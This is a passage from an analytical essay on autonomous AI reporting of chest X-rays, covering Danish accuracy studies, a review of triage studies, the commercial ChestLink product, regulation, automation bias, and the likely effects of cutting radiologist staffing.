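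Finally, this division of cases depends on taking the five experts' opinion as correct. Measured against the pooled answers of the other participants, CheXpert was only about as good as a typical radiologist, and an AI of that quality should probably handle fewer than 49% of the cases.

### Two Danish tests of unsupervised normal reports

Commercial software for autonomous reporting has a narrower scope than the system in this analysis. It reports only X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

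Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested one such tool on X-rays of 1,529 consecutive patients at four Danish hospitals. Three thoracic radiologists set the reference standard, judging 429 X-rays normal and 1,100 abnormal, including 617 with critical abnormalities. The tool classified 130 X-rays as normal with high confidence, 120 of them correctly. Those 120 made up 28% of the normal X-rays but 7.8% of all X-rays, because most X-rays were abnormal. Among outpatients, the share of all X-rays was 11.6%, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

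One of the ten mistakes was a critical case, which Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes as a faint sign of pneumonia. The AI's sensitivity was 99.1% for any abnormality and 99.8% for critical ones, compared with 72.3% and 93.5% for the radiologists' original reports.

That comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the software was credited with detecting an abnormality in every X-ray it did not confidently classify as normal, which was 1,399 of the 1,529. Software that never classified an X-ray as normal would have a sensitivity of 100% but save no work. The radiologists had to commit to a reading. "Abnormal" also covered minor and long-standing changes, which a radiologist may leave out of a report on purpose. The gap for critical findings is harder to explain in these ways, since the radiologists' reports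 missed 39 of them.

The share of X-rays that the AI can remove depends heavily on what counts as normal. For a second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner's team listed harmless findings and classed an X-ray as unremarkable if it showed nothing else. Of 1,961 X-rays, 730 were unremarkable. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, the software was Annalise Enterprise CXR, which its maker adapted to give one overall probability that an X-ray needed attention. The researchers tried three thresholds for this probability. The numbers of misses below are calculated from the sensitivities.

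| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays removed | Other X-rays removed by mistake | Share of all X-rays removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% |

Moving from the first threshold to the second removes 165 more unremarkable X-rays but adds about 11 misses, or one extra miss for every 15 X-rays removed. The next step removes only about three for each extra miss, which looks like a much worse trade-off.

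These thresholds may not work as well elsewhere. The researchers set them using the same X-rays on which they measured the results, but a hospital has to set its threshold before it knows which X-rays are abnormal. The strictest threshold also depends on the scores of just one or two abnormal X-rays. In an editorial that Diagnostic Imaging (2024) quotes, the Seoul radiologists Yoon and Hwang say they are concerned that both accuracy and the amount of work saved varied among the four Danish hospitals.

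### The AI's misses were more serious

In the second Danish study, researchers also tested whether an AI's misses are as harmful as a radiologist's. The original reports had described 158 of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays as unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it also missed 158. A thoracic radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether the AI or the report had made it. A finding was critical if this radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor, checked the patient's file or asked for another scan (RSNA, *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays*, 2024).

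| Severity of the miss | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

Only the difference in critical misses is statistically significant. Plesner attributes it to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's situation, information the AI lacks. Radiologists also deliberately omit some trivial findings, so more of their "misses" are harmless.

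The AI needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to make no more critical misses than the radiologists' reports. Requiring it only to match the radiologists' 87.2% would have roughly doubled the number of critical findings missed on these X-rays. All three thresholds in the earlier table are well above 95.4%, but they don't rule out serious mistakes. At 98.0%, the AI missed a 67-year-old woman's tumour, which looked like a harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist had reported it and sent the patient for a CT. At 99.0%, the AI would have left the X-ray for a radiologist.

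### From hospital wards to visa checks

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of this kind, and the table covers eight of them. The table's last two columns are calculated from the review's counts, many of which the reviewers worked out from published percentages.

| Setting | X-rays | Removed by the AI | Abnormal X-rays missed | Removed X-rays that were abnormal |
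|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (2023 study) | 1,529 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1 in 13 |
| Several hospitals, including GP and emergency patients | 3,887 | 15.0% | 0.4% | 1 in 45 |
| General hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 2.4% | 1 in 20 |
| East Kent hospitals, England | 993 | 39.3% | 0.6% | 1 in 130 |
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 53.0% | 8.0% | 1 in 49 |
| Health screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 1 in 140 |
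| Visa checks, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 1 in 1,000 |

The AI can remove far more X-rays where most people are healthy, and few of those it removes are abnormal. The last column can therefore look reassuring even when the AI is poor at finding disease. In India, the AI missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one removed X-ray in 1,000 was abnormal because only about 3 in 1,000 of all the X-rays were. In Denmark, one in 13 of the removed X-rays was abnormal, although the AI missed fewer than 1% of abnormalities. A hospital needs to know what share of removed X-rays were abnormal, what share of abnormalities the AI missed, and how serious the misses were.

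The review reports that the AI removed an average of 42.3% of X-rays. It calls this a weighted average, but the figure matches a simple average, in which a sample of 810 X-rays counts as much as a sample of 1.3 million. It also lists the Danish share as 28%, which is the share of normal X-rays removed rather than of all X-rays. So 42.3% is not a useful forecast for any particular hospital.

The reviewers conclude that autonomous sorting is ready for clinical use. Their most favourable evidence is a Moscow study led by the review's first author, in which the software sorted a continuous stream of 575,549 preventive X-rays and removed 54.8% of them. According to the review, it missed 290 abnormal X-rays and raised no false alarms, giving a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100%.

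Those figures are hard to believe. If there were no false alarms, all 260,058 X-rays that the AI did not remove were abnormal, which is 45% of a population having preventive checks. The review gives a usual range of 1% to 20% for abnormal chest X-rays. Most likely, the calculation counted every X-ray the AI left for a radiologist as abnormal, which would also inflate the sensitivity. If 1% of the X-rays were really abnormal, the AI's 290 misses would be about 5% of the abnormal ones, and if 10% were, about 0.5%. The more informative result is that about 1 in 1,090 of the removed X-rays was abnormal, which is similar to the rate in India, where the AI missed a third of the disease.

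In the LungIMPACT trial, 55 patients whose X-rays the AI called normal were later diagnosed with lung cancer. Woznitza and colleagues found that the human reader had also reported 33 of these patients' X-rays as normal, so letting the AI report alone would have made no difference to them, unless its opinion had influenced the reader. If the hospitals had let the AI report every X-ray it called normal, the other 22 patients would have received a normal report instead of an abnormal one, about one for every 4,240 X-rays in the trial. The trial did not set up the software to rule out disease, and with a lower threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal, the AI might have flagged some of the 22.

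### ChestLink and the problem of auditing it

Autonomous reporting of chest X-rays has been on sale in Europe since 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit launched ChestLink. Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. ChestLink marks as many as 75 kinds of finding on the X-rays it leaves to a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues instead favour having radiologists read most of the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's opinion.

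Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends introducing the software in three stages. It first analyses the hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could remove from radiologists' workload. It then writes preliminary reports on new X-rays while hospital staff and Oxipit's own doctors monitor them. It reports without supervision only in the third stage. The second stage is a sensible precaution, but staff who can see that the AI has reported an X-ray as normal may be too ready to agree. A silent trial, like the one Storey and colleagues ran, avoids that problem.

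According to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, ChestLink has been adopted by Leiden University Medical Centre, a Dutch teaching hospital that takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which performs 110,000 chest examinations a year, uses it for preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. The software should be able to report a much larger share of X-rays without a radiologist at these check-ups than at a teaching hospital.

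Both accounts rely on the company, and the fact that a hospital has installed the software or signed a contract for it doesn't show how many abnormalities it misses. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger British evaluation, which compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. The reports described 45% of the X-rays as normal. But such a comparison measures agreement with the reports, which can also be wrong. In Denmark, the reports missed more critical findings than the AI did. Only two of the 11 studies in the review by Vasilev and colleagues tested the AI prospectively, on new X-rays as they came in.

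When software reports X-rays alone, its mistakes are hard to find, because hospitals normally detect errors by comparing two people's readings and there is no second reading to compare. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI signed off. They doubt that waiting for reports of harm would be enough, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices. For the same reason, a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the software is safe. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company says it has processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incident reported. But if software labels a small cancer normal, nobody can report the error until someone looks at the old image again.

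To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 removed X-rays is abnormal, a hospital would need to re-read about 3,000 of them and find no abnormalities. If ChestLink removed 8.5% of Leiden's chest X-rays, as the tool in the first Danish study would have, it would remove about 2,000 a year. Radiologists would have to re-read every one for a year and a half, so the tool would save them no reading work during that time. A screening service that removed 40,000 a year could reach the same confidence in a year by re-reading one in 13.

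### What regulators allow

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark before a company can sell it. ChestLink was the first autonomous chest X-ray product to receive one in Class IIb, the second-highest of the four risk classes. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that the company Vara received a certificate in September 2026 that lets its breast-screening software report normal mammograms in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review. National law may still require a doctor to read the image, even if the software has a CE mark.

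In the UK, the radiation regulations that require a human signature (IR(ME)R) also define a report as a clinical evaluation, which depends on the patient's history as well as the image. Nash and colleagues point out that even if Parliament changed this, hospitals would still need radiologists for patients who refuse AI-only reporting, because data protection law gives people the right to opt out of significant decisions made entirely by automated processing. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. Under the instructions for current products, the professional who uses them is usually responsible, which makes little sense if no professional looks at the image. Patients may also object. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

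In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to use, has not recommended any AI product for interpreting chest X-rays, even with a radiologist checking. Woznitza and colleagues report that NICE found too little evidence to recommend anything beyond careful evaluation. One concern was that frequent flags could make readers less alert to abnormalities the AI had missed, or less willing to believe the AI at all. NICE named the LungIMPACT trial as the only study that might answer the important clinical questions, but the trial did not test unsupervised AI reports.

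The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally approved AI as support for a doctor. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes software, cleared in September, that detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and marks where they are. Software that drafts whole reports is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the FDA gave Harrison.ai's product a Breakthrough Device Designation, which Aidoc's First Read also has, but the FDA has cleared neither product. Harrison.ai says a radiologist would approve every report. By the company's count, only 16% of devices with this designation have reached the market.

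The FDA still oversees any software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis under guidance published in January 2026, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). Services that interpret images online for consumers generally fall under its oversight too. In 2020 the ACR and RSNA asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, and argued that AI as safe as the doctors it would replace was "a long way off". More recently, in comments on a petition to exempt some detection software from review, the ACR asked the FDA to define qualified users as people trained to interpret images without the software's help.

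### The RSNA debate on autonomy

At RSNA's 2025 annual meeting, radiologists debated whether AI should read chest X-rays alone (RSNA, 2026). Warren Gefter of Penn Medicine argued that current models are not accurate, reliable, trustworthy or comprehensive enough. Saurabh Jha, also a radiologist at Penn, replied that doctors no longer use chest X-rays to make a diagnosis, so reading them no longer requires a medical degree and AI is more than capable of it. In an informal poll by the meeting's newspaper, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

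Jha's premise may fit hospitals where a CT is easy to get, but it doesn't fit English general practice. In LungIMPACT, lung cancer patients waited a median of 72 days for a CT when both the AI and the reporter called the X-ray normal, compared with 8 days when both called it abnormal. Cancers that nobody sees on an X-ray are probably smaller or better hidden, but doctors still use the report to help decide who gets a CT quickly, so a wrong normal report can delay a patient's CT by months, whether or not a radiologist signed it.

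Amy Hong, the Stanford radiologist whom RSNA asked to comment, also thinks AI is not ready. She mainly objects to generative models, which she estimates put invented or unsupported statements in 15–20% of their reports. In her comparison of four models, the rate ranged from 5% to 55%. She expects developers to fix this soon, but says autonomy requires "zero hallucination", consistent findings and clear rules on legal responsibility.

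Her figures have little bearing on a product like ChestLink, which issues only normal reports and never has to describe disease. Its typical error is a missed abnormality. Radiologists don't meet a standard of zero misses either, since their reports in the second Danish study contained 14 critical ones. Gefter's demand that the software be comprehensive is a more serious obstacle, because a normal report covers everything visible on the image, including findings that the developers never trained the software to recognise.

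## What happens when staffing is cut to match the automation?

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs the largest public hospital system in the United States, the 11-hospital NYC Health + Hospitals, proposed that AI read images first and that radiologists double-check only the abnormal ones. He was speaking on a panel held by Crain's New York Business. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* quotes him: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", provided hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Katz was talking mainly about breast screening, where he expected "major savings", but he also mentioned X-rays. If hospitals applied his plan to chest X-rays, the AI would autonomously report every X-ray it called normal.

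Two other chief executives on the panel were sympathetic. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, said it would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network said that when its AI calls a mammogram negative in a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Few of these women have cancer, though, so those 3 could be a much larger share of the cancers. If 50 in 10,000 had cancer (an assumed figure), the AI would be missing about 6% of them.

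Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately lead to deaths. The union for doctors in Katz's own hospitals, Doctors Council (2026), asked management to use technology that strengthens doctors' judgement instead of replacing it. Jack Brunner, the radiology director at Los Angeles County's health system, questioned the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, radiologists account for less than 1% of that system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would therefore save under $92 million a year before software costs, but the system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years.

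Seth, a radiologist who works for the software vendor Rad AI, adds in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that vendors disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis, which could leave hospitals with new legal costs. In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School compares the radiologist to an airline pilot. Planes can fly almost by themselves, but Succi would still choose one with two pilots.

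No published study appears to have measured how cutting the number of radiologists who read chest X-rays affects errors. The closest evidence comes from a CT study, a pathology experiment, breast screening trials and a company's account of its own staff cuts.

### From 400 radiologists to 160

iKang, a Chinese company that provides annual check-ups mostly for employers, cut its radiologists by 60% after introducing AI. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, describe how it did so. iKang has more than 150 branches and reads 7 to 8 million images a year, mostly CT scans and X-rays. Each branch used to have two or three radiologists, who divided the images between them. The company began testing AI in 2021 and extended it to every branch in 2025. The AI now marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist, usually at one of 16 regional centres,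 reads the whole image and makes the final judgement.

iKang estimates that reading time fell by about half, but that doesn't fully explain the cut. If each image takes half as long, 200 radiologists can do the work of 400. The company kept 160. With 8 million images a year, the average radiologist went from 20,000 images to 50,000, or from 80 to 200 per working day if there are 250 working days in a year. Pooling the work in regional centres probably reduced idle time, and iKang also pays bonuses for extra readings. Some of the increase may therefore come from radiologists working harder or longer.

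According to the company, the rate of missed diagnoses and misreadings fell, and customer complaints dropped by about half from a small number. But Gong and colleagues give no error rates, and complaints are a poor measure of missed disease, because someone whose early tumour was missed at a check-up may not find out for years.

Even if accuracy did improve, the AI may not be the reason. iKang chose which radiologists to keep partly by their error rates, raised their pay and began to penalise errors found in a sample of their readings. It also sent images from smaller cities to more experienced specialists. Any of these changes could have reduced errors without AI, so a hospital that cut its staff by 60% and copied only the software might not get the same results.

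### Twice as many CT scans per radiologist

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, at a large American health system. Eight sites installed AI software between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists who read these scans averaged 5.3 a month before the AI and 10.4 afterwards, while patients' death rates stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that AI improved the workflow without harming patients.

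The study doesn't show that AI allowed each radiologist to do twice as much work. Ten scans a month is about one every two working days, a small part of most radiologists' jobs, and the researchers didn't count the other scans they read. A hospital could produce the same increase per radiologist by assigning these scans to fewer people. 187 radiologists signed them in the AI period, compared with 309 in the longer period before it. The researchers acknowledge that changes in the workforce or long-term staffing trends could explain the increase.

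The study also doesn't show that radiologists read faster. The average time per scan held steady at about 3.6 hours. The study sometimes calls this reading time, but it runs from the doctor's order to the diagnosis. Most of it is probably waiting, so a change of a few minutes in how long the radiologist looked at the images would be hard to see. One explanation the researchers offer for higher productivity is that AI moved urgent scans up the queue, but for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived after the scan was already open.

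Death rates are not sensitive enough to rule out harm. According to the paper, mortality from pulmonary embolism is more than 30% without treatment and less than 10% with it, so a missed clot raises a patient's risk of dying by at least about 20 percentage points. If radiologists missed an extra clot in one of every 200 patients, they would miss about 210 more clots among the 42,028 patients in the AI period. But 30-day mortality, which was 5%, would rise by only about 0.1 points, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.15 points between two groups of this size.

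Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. If they had learned which flags to believe, they could perhaps check more scans safely. If the drop reflected automation bias, their checks were already failing, and a heavier workload would weaken them further.

Follow-up scans can't settle the question, because only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and treatment may have dissolved some clots by then. The radiologists who disagreed with the AI most showed a hint of automation bias. Those near the top of the range rejected about 65% of its positive results at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth. The researchers think these radiologists may have deferred to the AI too much for a time, then returned to judging independently. If so, a hospital that set its staffing in the second year would have done so when its radiologists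 were least critical of the AI.

### Ten seconds to decide

Fewer radiologists usually means less time per image. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested how time pressure affects experts using AI advice in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half the images, an on-screen clock counted down from ten seconds.

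The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert was on the correct side of a 25% threshold without AI but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. There were 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it did seem to make the bias more severe. In these cases, the experts' final answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

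A gap of 8.4 points could easily be due to chance, since there were 19 cases on each side and errors varied widely. The full set of 560 estimates gives stronger evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. Their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), a statistically significant increase. The AI also made their estimates more accurate on average, with or without the countdown, so greater reliance wasn't always harmful.

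Some of the 38 cases may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who make the same estimate twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes cross a threshold even without AI, and no group repeated the task without it to show how often. A countdown on each image also differs from a long worklist, where a radiologist can spend three minutes on a difficult X-ray and make up the time elsewhere. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The experiment gives a reason to measure errors on chest X-rays at a higher workload, but it can't predict how many there would be.

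### Removing the second reader or the only one

The best evidence that AI can safely replace human reading comes from breast screening. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites the Swedish MASAI trial, in which screening with AI support performed as well as standard screening with 44% less reading. A British trial found a similar result with a 46% reduction. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which makes imaging equipment.

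Both trials compared AI with double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine every mammogram. Some European programmes use double reading to catch more cancers, although it doubles the work and most mammograms are normal (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). Double reading of 1,000 mammograms takes 2,000 readings, so a 44% cut leaves 1,120, which is still more than one per mammogram on average.

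Chest X-rays usually get only one reading. If a hospital made the same 44% cut, 1,000 X-rays would get 560 readings, and nobody would look at the other 440. MASAI therefore provides good evidence that AI can replace a second radiologist in breast screening, but little evidence about what happens when AI replaces the only radiologist.

A Norwegian study that Yao and Chae discuss is closer to Katz's proposal. Its researchers ran AI on 30,724 past breast scans and calculated what would have happened if radiologists had read only those with a high AI score. The radiologists would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on what they would do with the time they saved. But the study was retrospective, and radiologists look for fewer things on a breast scan than on a chest X-ray, which may show a pneumothorax,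 a broken rib or a misplaced tube as well as cancer.

### Why the AI's rare misses are hard to catch

A hospital could have fewer radiologists check all the X-rays instead of leaving some unread. Each radiologist would then have to notice the occasional X-ray on which the AI had missed something. The laboratory and mammography experiments described earlier found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They tend to stop searching sooner and need more convincing before they report one.

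An AI's misses are much rarer than the disease. In the invented hospital from the start, one X-ray in 100 shows cancer and the AI's sensitivity is 90%, so one X-ray in 1,000 shows a cancer that the AI has missed. A radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day would see one of these every ten working days. If the AI's sensitivity improved to 99%, the radiologist would see one every 100 working days, or about two a year. The radiologist might overlook those too and never find out.

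As the software gets better, its errors become rarer, and radiologists find it harder to keep watching for them. Succi's pilots have instruments that warn them when something is wrong, but a radiologist whose AI has missed a tumour sees an unmarked image, just as they do for hundreds of healthy patients.

Staffing cuts could make radiologists more tired. *Errors in Radiology* reports that long periods at the screen seem to be associated with more errors, particularly in the search for small lung nodules, possibly because radiologists' eyes get tired. It suggests that AI could help by shortening reading time. But if a hospital cuts staff in proportion to the time saved, each remaining radiologist spends just as long at the screen and looks at more images, so patients would lose the benefit of a less tired reader.

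Checking the AI can be tiring. Andrew Moriarity, president of a Michigan radiology practice and a self-described AI optimist, says today's tools add to his mental load: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI" (Issue Number One, *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated*, 2026).

In one of the three forecasts in Beger and colleagues' paper, the radiologist Christoph Agten imagines that by 2035 a large remote workforce could be reviewing AI output at high volume for little more than a trainee's pay. Nobody has tested this arrangement on a large scale. Errors would be rare and workloads heavy, and unless someone regularly re-examined the same images, the hospital could not tell an attentive reviewer from one who approved everything.

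### What happens when the AI stops working well

Software that has worked for years can become less accurate after an update or when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Warren Gefter, the retired Penn radiologist who argued against autonomous reporting at RSNA, says in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that autonomous AI would need reliable, continuous monitoring for such changes, and that no methods for this exist. According to Beger and colleagues, most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to monitor the AI they already use. Cutting staff would leave even fewer people to do it.

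An invented example shows how much an independent check helps in that situation. Of 10,000 chest X-rays, 100 show cancer. An alert radiologist finds 60% of the cancers that the AI misses, while one who has come to rely on the AI finds 40%.

| AI's sensitivity | Cancers the AI misses | Still missed with an alert radiologist | Still missed with a reliant radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
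| 99% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 70%, after a fault | 30 | 12 | 18 |

Switching from the first AI to the second is clearly worthwhile, even if the better software makes radiologists less careful. With the 99% AI, an alert radiologist catches only one more cancer in every 50,000 X-rays than a reliant one. After the fault, the difference is six cancers in 10,000 X-rays. A hospital that judged its radiologists only while the AI was working well would miss this benefit and could easily conclude that it was paying them for nothing.

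The radiologists must also have the skill to find those cancers alone. Beger and colleagues write that AI could cause doctors in training to never learn the basics, lose skills they already have, or learn the AI's mistakes. How much this will affect radiologists is still unknown. iKang kept mostly experienced radiologists, who had learned by reading images themselves. If other employers do the same and hire fewer juniors, it is unclear who will replace the experienced radiologists when they retire.

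A hospital might also move the checking to less specialised staff. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* quotes a warning against using the AI's good performance as a reason to replace a specialist radiologist with a primary care doctor. Much of that performance comes from an expert reviewing the output, and a study of specialists using AI can't show how well it would work with less specialised staff.

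Spare capacity matters when the software fails completely. At Northwestern, reports took about 18% longer without AI drafts than with them. Suppose a department has to report 1,000 X-rays a day and keeps only enough radiologists to do so with drafts. If the software goes down, they can report about 845 a day, and the other 155 have to wait. After five days, the backlog is about 780. When the software comes back, each day's new X-rays will take up all the radiologists' time, so the backlog won't clear unless someone works overtime. With 5% spare capacity, they could clear it in about 16 days.

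iKang would have a bigger problem. If AI halves reading time, losing it doubles reading time, and the remaining radiologists could read at most half of the usual images. At 8 million images a year, about 11,000 a day would go unread. A check-up company can postpone appointments, but an emergency department can't.

### The hours saved on 1,000 chest X-rays

Before cutting staff, a hospital has to subtract the work that AI creates from the time it saves. The calculation below is only an illustration, because its figures come from different hospitals using different software. It combines the time saved in Chicago, about 29 seconds per report, with the 30.3% disagreement rate in LungIMPACT, and assumes that a second reader examines every disagreement.

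Saving 29 seconds on each of 1,000 X-rays frees 8.1 hours. There would be 303 disagreements, and if each takes the second reader *t* seconds, the net saving in hours is

(1,000 × 29 − 303 × *t*) ÷ 3,600.

| Second reader's time per disagreement | Hours spent | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 60 seconds | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 96 seconds | 8.1 | 0 |
| 120 seconds | 10.1 | −2.0 |

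If the second reading takes 60 seconds per disagreement, more than three fifths of the time saved is lost, and at 96 seconds all of it is. Without drafts, the 1,000 reports would take about 52.6 hours at Northwestern's average. Judging by reporting time alone, a hospital could cut staffing by 15%, but with 60-second second readings included, it could cut just under 6%. A department of 20 radiologists who did only this work would then lose about one post instead of three.

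Follow-up CTs could use up the rest. The reviewers in LungIMPACT recommended a CT for suspected lung cancer or a nodule on about 13 X-rays per 1,000. Reading 13 chest CTs would take about two hours at the small CT pilot's median of 573 seconds each. The original reports, written without the AI, had already recommended some of those CTs, so two hours is closer to an upper limit on the added work.

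The result also depends heavily on how much time the software saves to begin with. Software that only marks findings saved Korean radiologists 1.5 seconds per X-ray, or 25 minutes per 1,000. A second reader would use up those 25 minutes by spending five seconds on each disagreement. Hospitals can reduce the work by having one radiologist quickly filter the disagreements first, as in the double-reading study by Topff and colleagues, but that radiologist may discard some real misses.

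Skipping the second readings would preserve the full saving, but nobody would look again at the X-rays that only the AI had flagged as abnormal. In LungIMPACT, that group included 53 patients with lung cancer, about 0.57 per 1,000 X-rays. If a second reader recognised all of those cancers, the department would spend about nine hours on second readings for each cancer found. That seems a reasonable use of a radiologist's time. In practice, the second reader would miss some of the cancers and send healthy people for CTs.

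### When the alternative is a late report

The case for Katz's proposal is stronger where there aren't enough radiologists. Patients may be better off with an AI reading that misses some cancers than with an X-ray that nobody reads for weeks. In its 2025 census, the Royal College of Radiologists put the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or more than 2,300 full-time doctors (*UK radiology workforce gap widens*). Without action, the college expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030. The UK has 10.3 radiologists, including trainees, per 100,000 people, against an average of 12.8 in the OECD group of mostly rich countries (AuntMinnieEurope, *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*). Small acute hospitals have the largest gaps, according to the college's *Clinical Radiology and Clinical Oncology Workforce Censuses* (2026).

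The shortage leads to long waits. In 2024, 976,000 scans in England took more than a month to report, 28% more than the year before (Royal College of Radiologists, *Radiology delays worst on record despite spend on private providers soaring*). In 2025 the number was again nearly a million (AuntMinnieEurope, *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*). These figures cover several kinds of scan, and the college, which represents radiologists, is campaigning for more training posts. Delays this long can harm patients, even though LungIMPACT found no faster diagnosis when reports arrived 13 hours sooner.

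Hospitals short of radiologists may still cut or freeze posts. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce* reports that 36% of the UK's radiology departments had a freeze on hiring radiologists in 2025, up from 19% in 2024. A hospital can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone by leaving vacancies unfilled and expecting AI to cover the work. It may never announce this as a staffing cut, so nobody may think to measure errors before and after the change.

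Instead of cutting staff, British hospitals could spend less on outside help. The college reports in *NHS spent record £1.4bn on short-term fixes to radiologist shortage* that the UK spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff to cope with radiology work. If AI freed three hours per 1,000 X-rays, a hospital could save money by sending fewer scans to private companies, and it would still have its own radiologists to step in if the software failed.

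In the United States, AI hasn't yet reduced demand for radiologists overall. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, and Gong and colleagues cite a report that the Mayo Clinic increased its radiology staff by 55% over a decade. Readers responding to Beger and colleagues' forecasts offered one explanation, that cheaper or faster reading encourages doctors to order more scans. Digital image archives and speech recognition also saved radiologists time, which hospitals filled with more work. Prashant Warier, who founded the company behind LungIMPACT's software, told Issue Number One that the software's main selling point was earlier diagnosis, more than a lower workload.

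Even a severe shortage doesn't necessarily justify letting AI report X-rays alone. Suppose the invented hospital's 1,000 X-rays would all wait a month for a radiologist. If the AI sorts them and the radiologist reads the 108 flagged ones first, nine of the ten patients with cancer get a prompt reading, and the tenth still waits a month. Under Katz's plan, the nine would get the same prompt reading, but the tenth would immediately receive a report saying the X-ray was normal, and no radiologist would check it. The 891 healthy people who were not flagged would get their results sooner, and the radiologist would have 892 fewer X-rays to read.

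If the hospital can eventually read all its X-rays, using the AI to prioritise them gives the flagged patients the same benefit as autonomous reporting, without telling a patient whose disease the AI missed that nothing is wrong. The argument for autonomous reporting is much stronger if the backlog keeps growing or the hospital has no radiologist, because a person might then never read that patient's X-ray under either plan.
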